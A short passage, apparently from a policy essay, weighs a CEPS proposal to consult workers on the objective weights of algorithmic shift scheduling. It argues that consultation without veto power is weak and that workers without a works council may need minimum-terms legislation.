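Of the instruments discussed here, this one targets the objective most directly, and examples like the car-parts factory support CEPS's claim that the mathematics isn't the obstacle. Its weakness is that it lets workers take part in a decision but not block it. An employer could accept every term CEPS suggests, consult staff about the weights, and then choose weights too small to alter a single shift. A German works council could refuse to approve such a program. CEPS prefers giving workers a say to regulating these systems heavily, but in workplaces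 without a council or a strong union, workers may also need a law that sets minimum terms.
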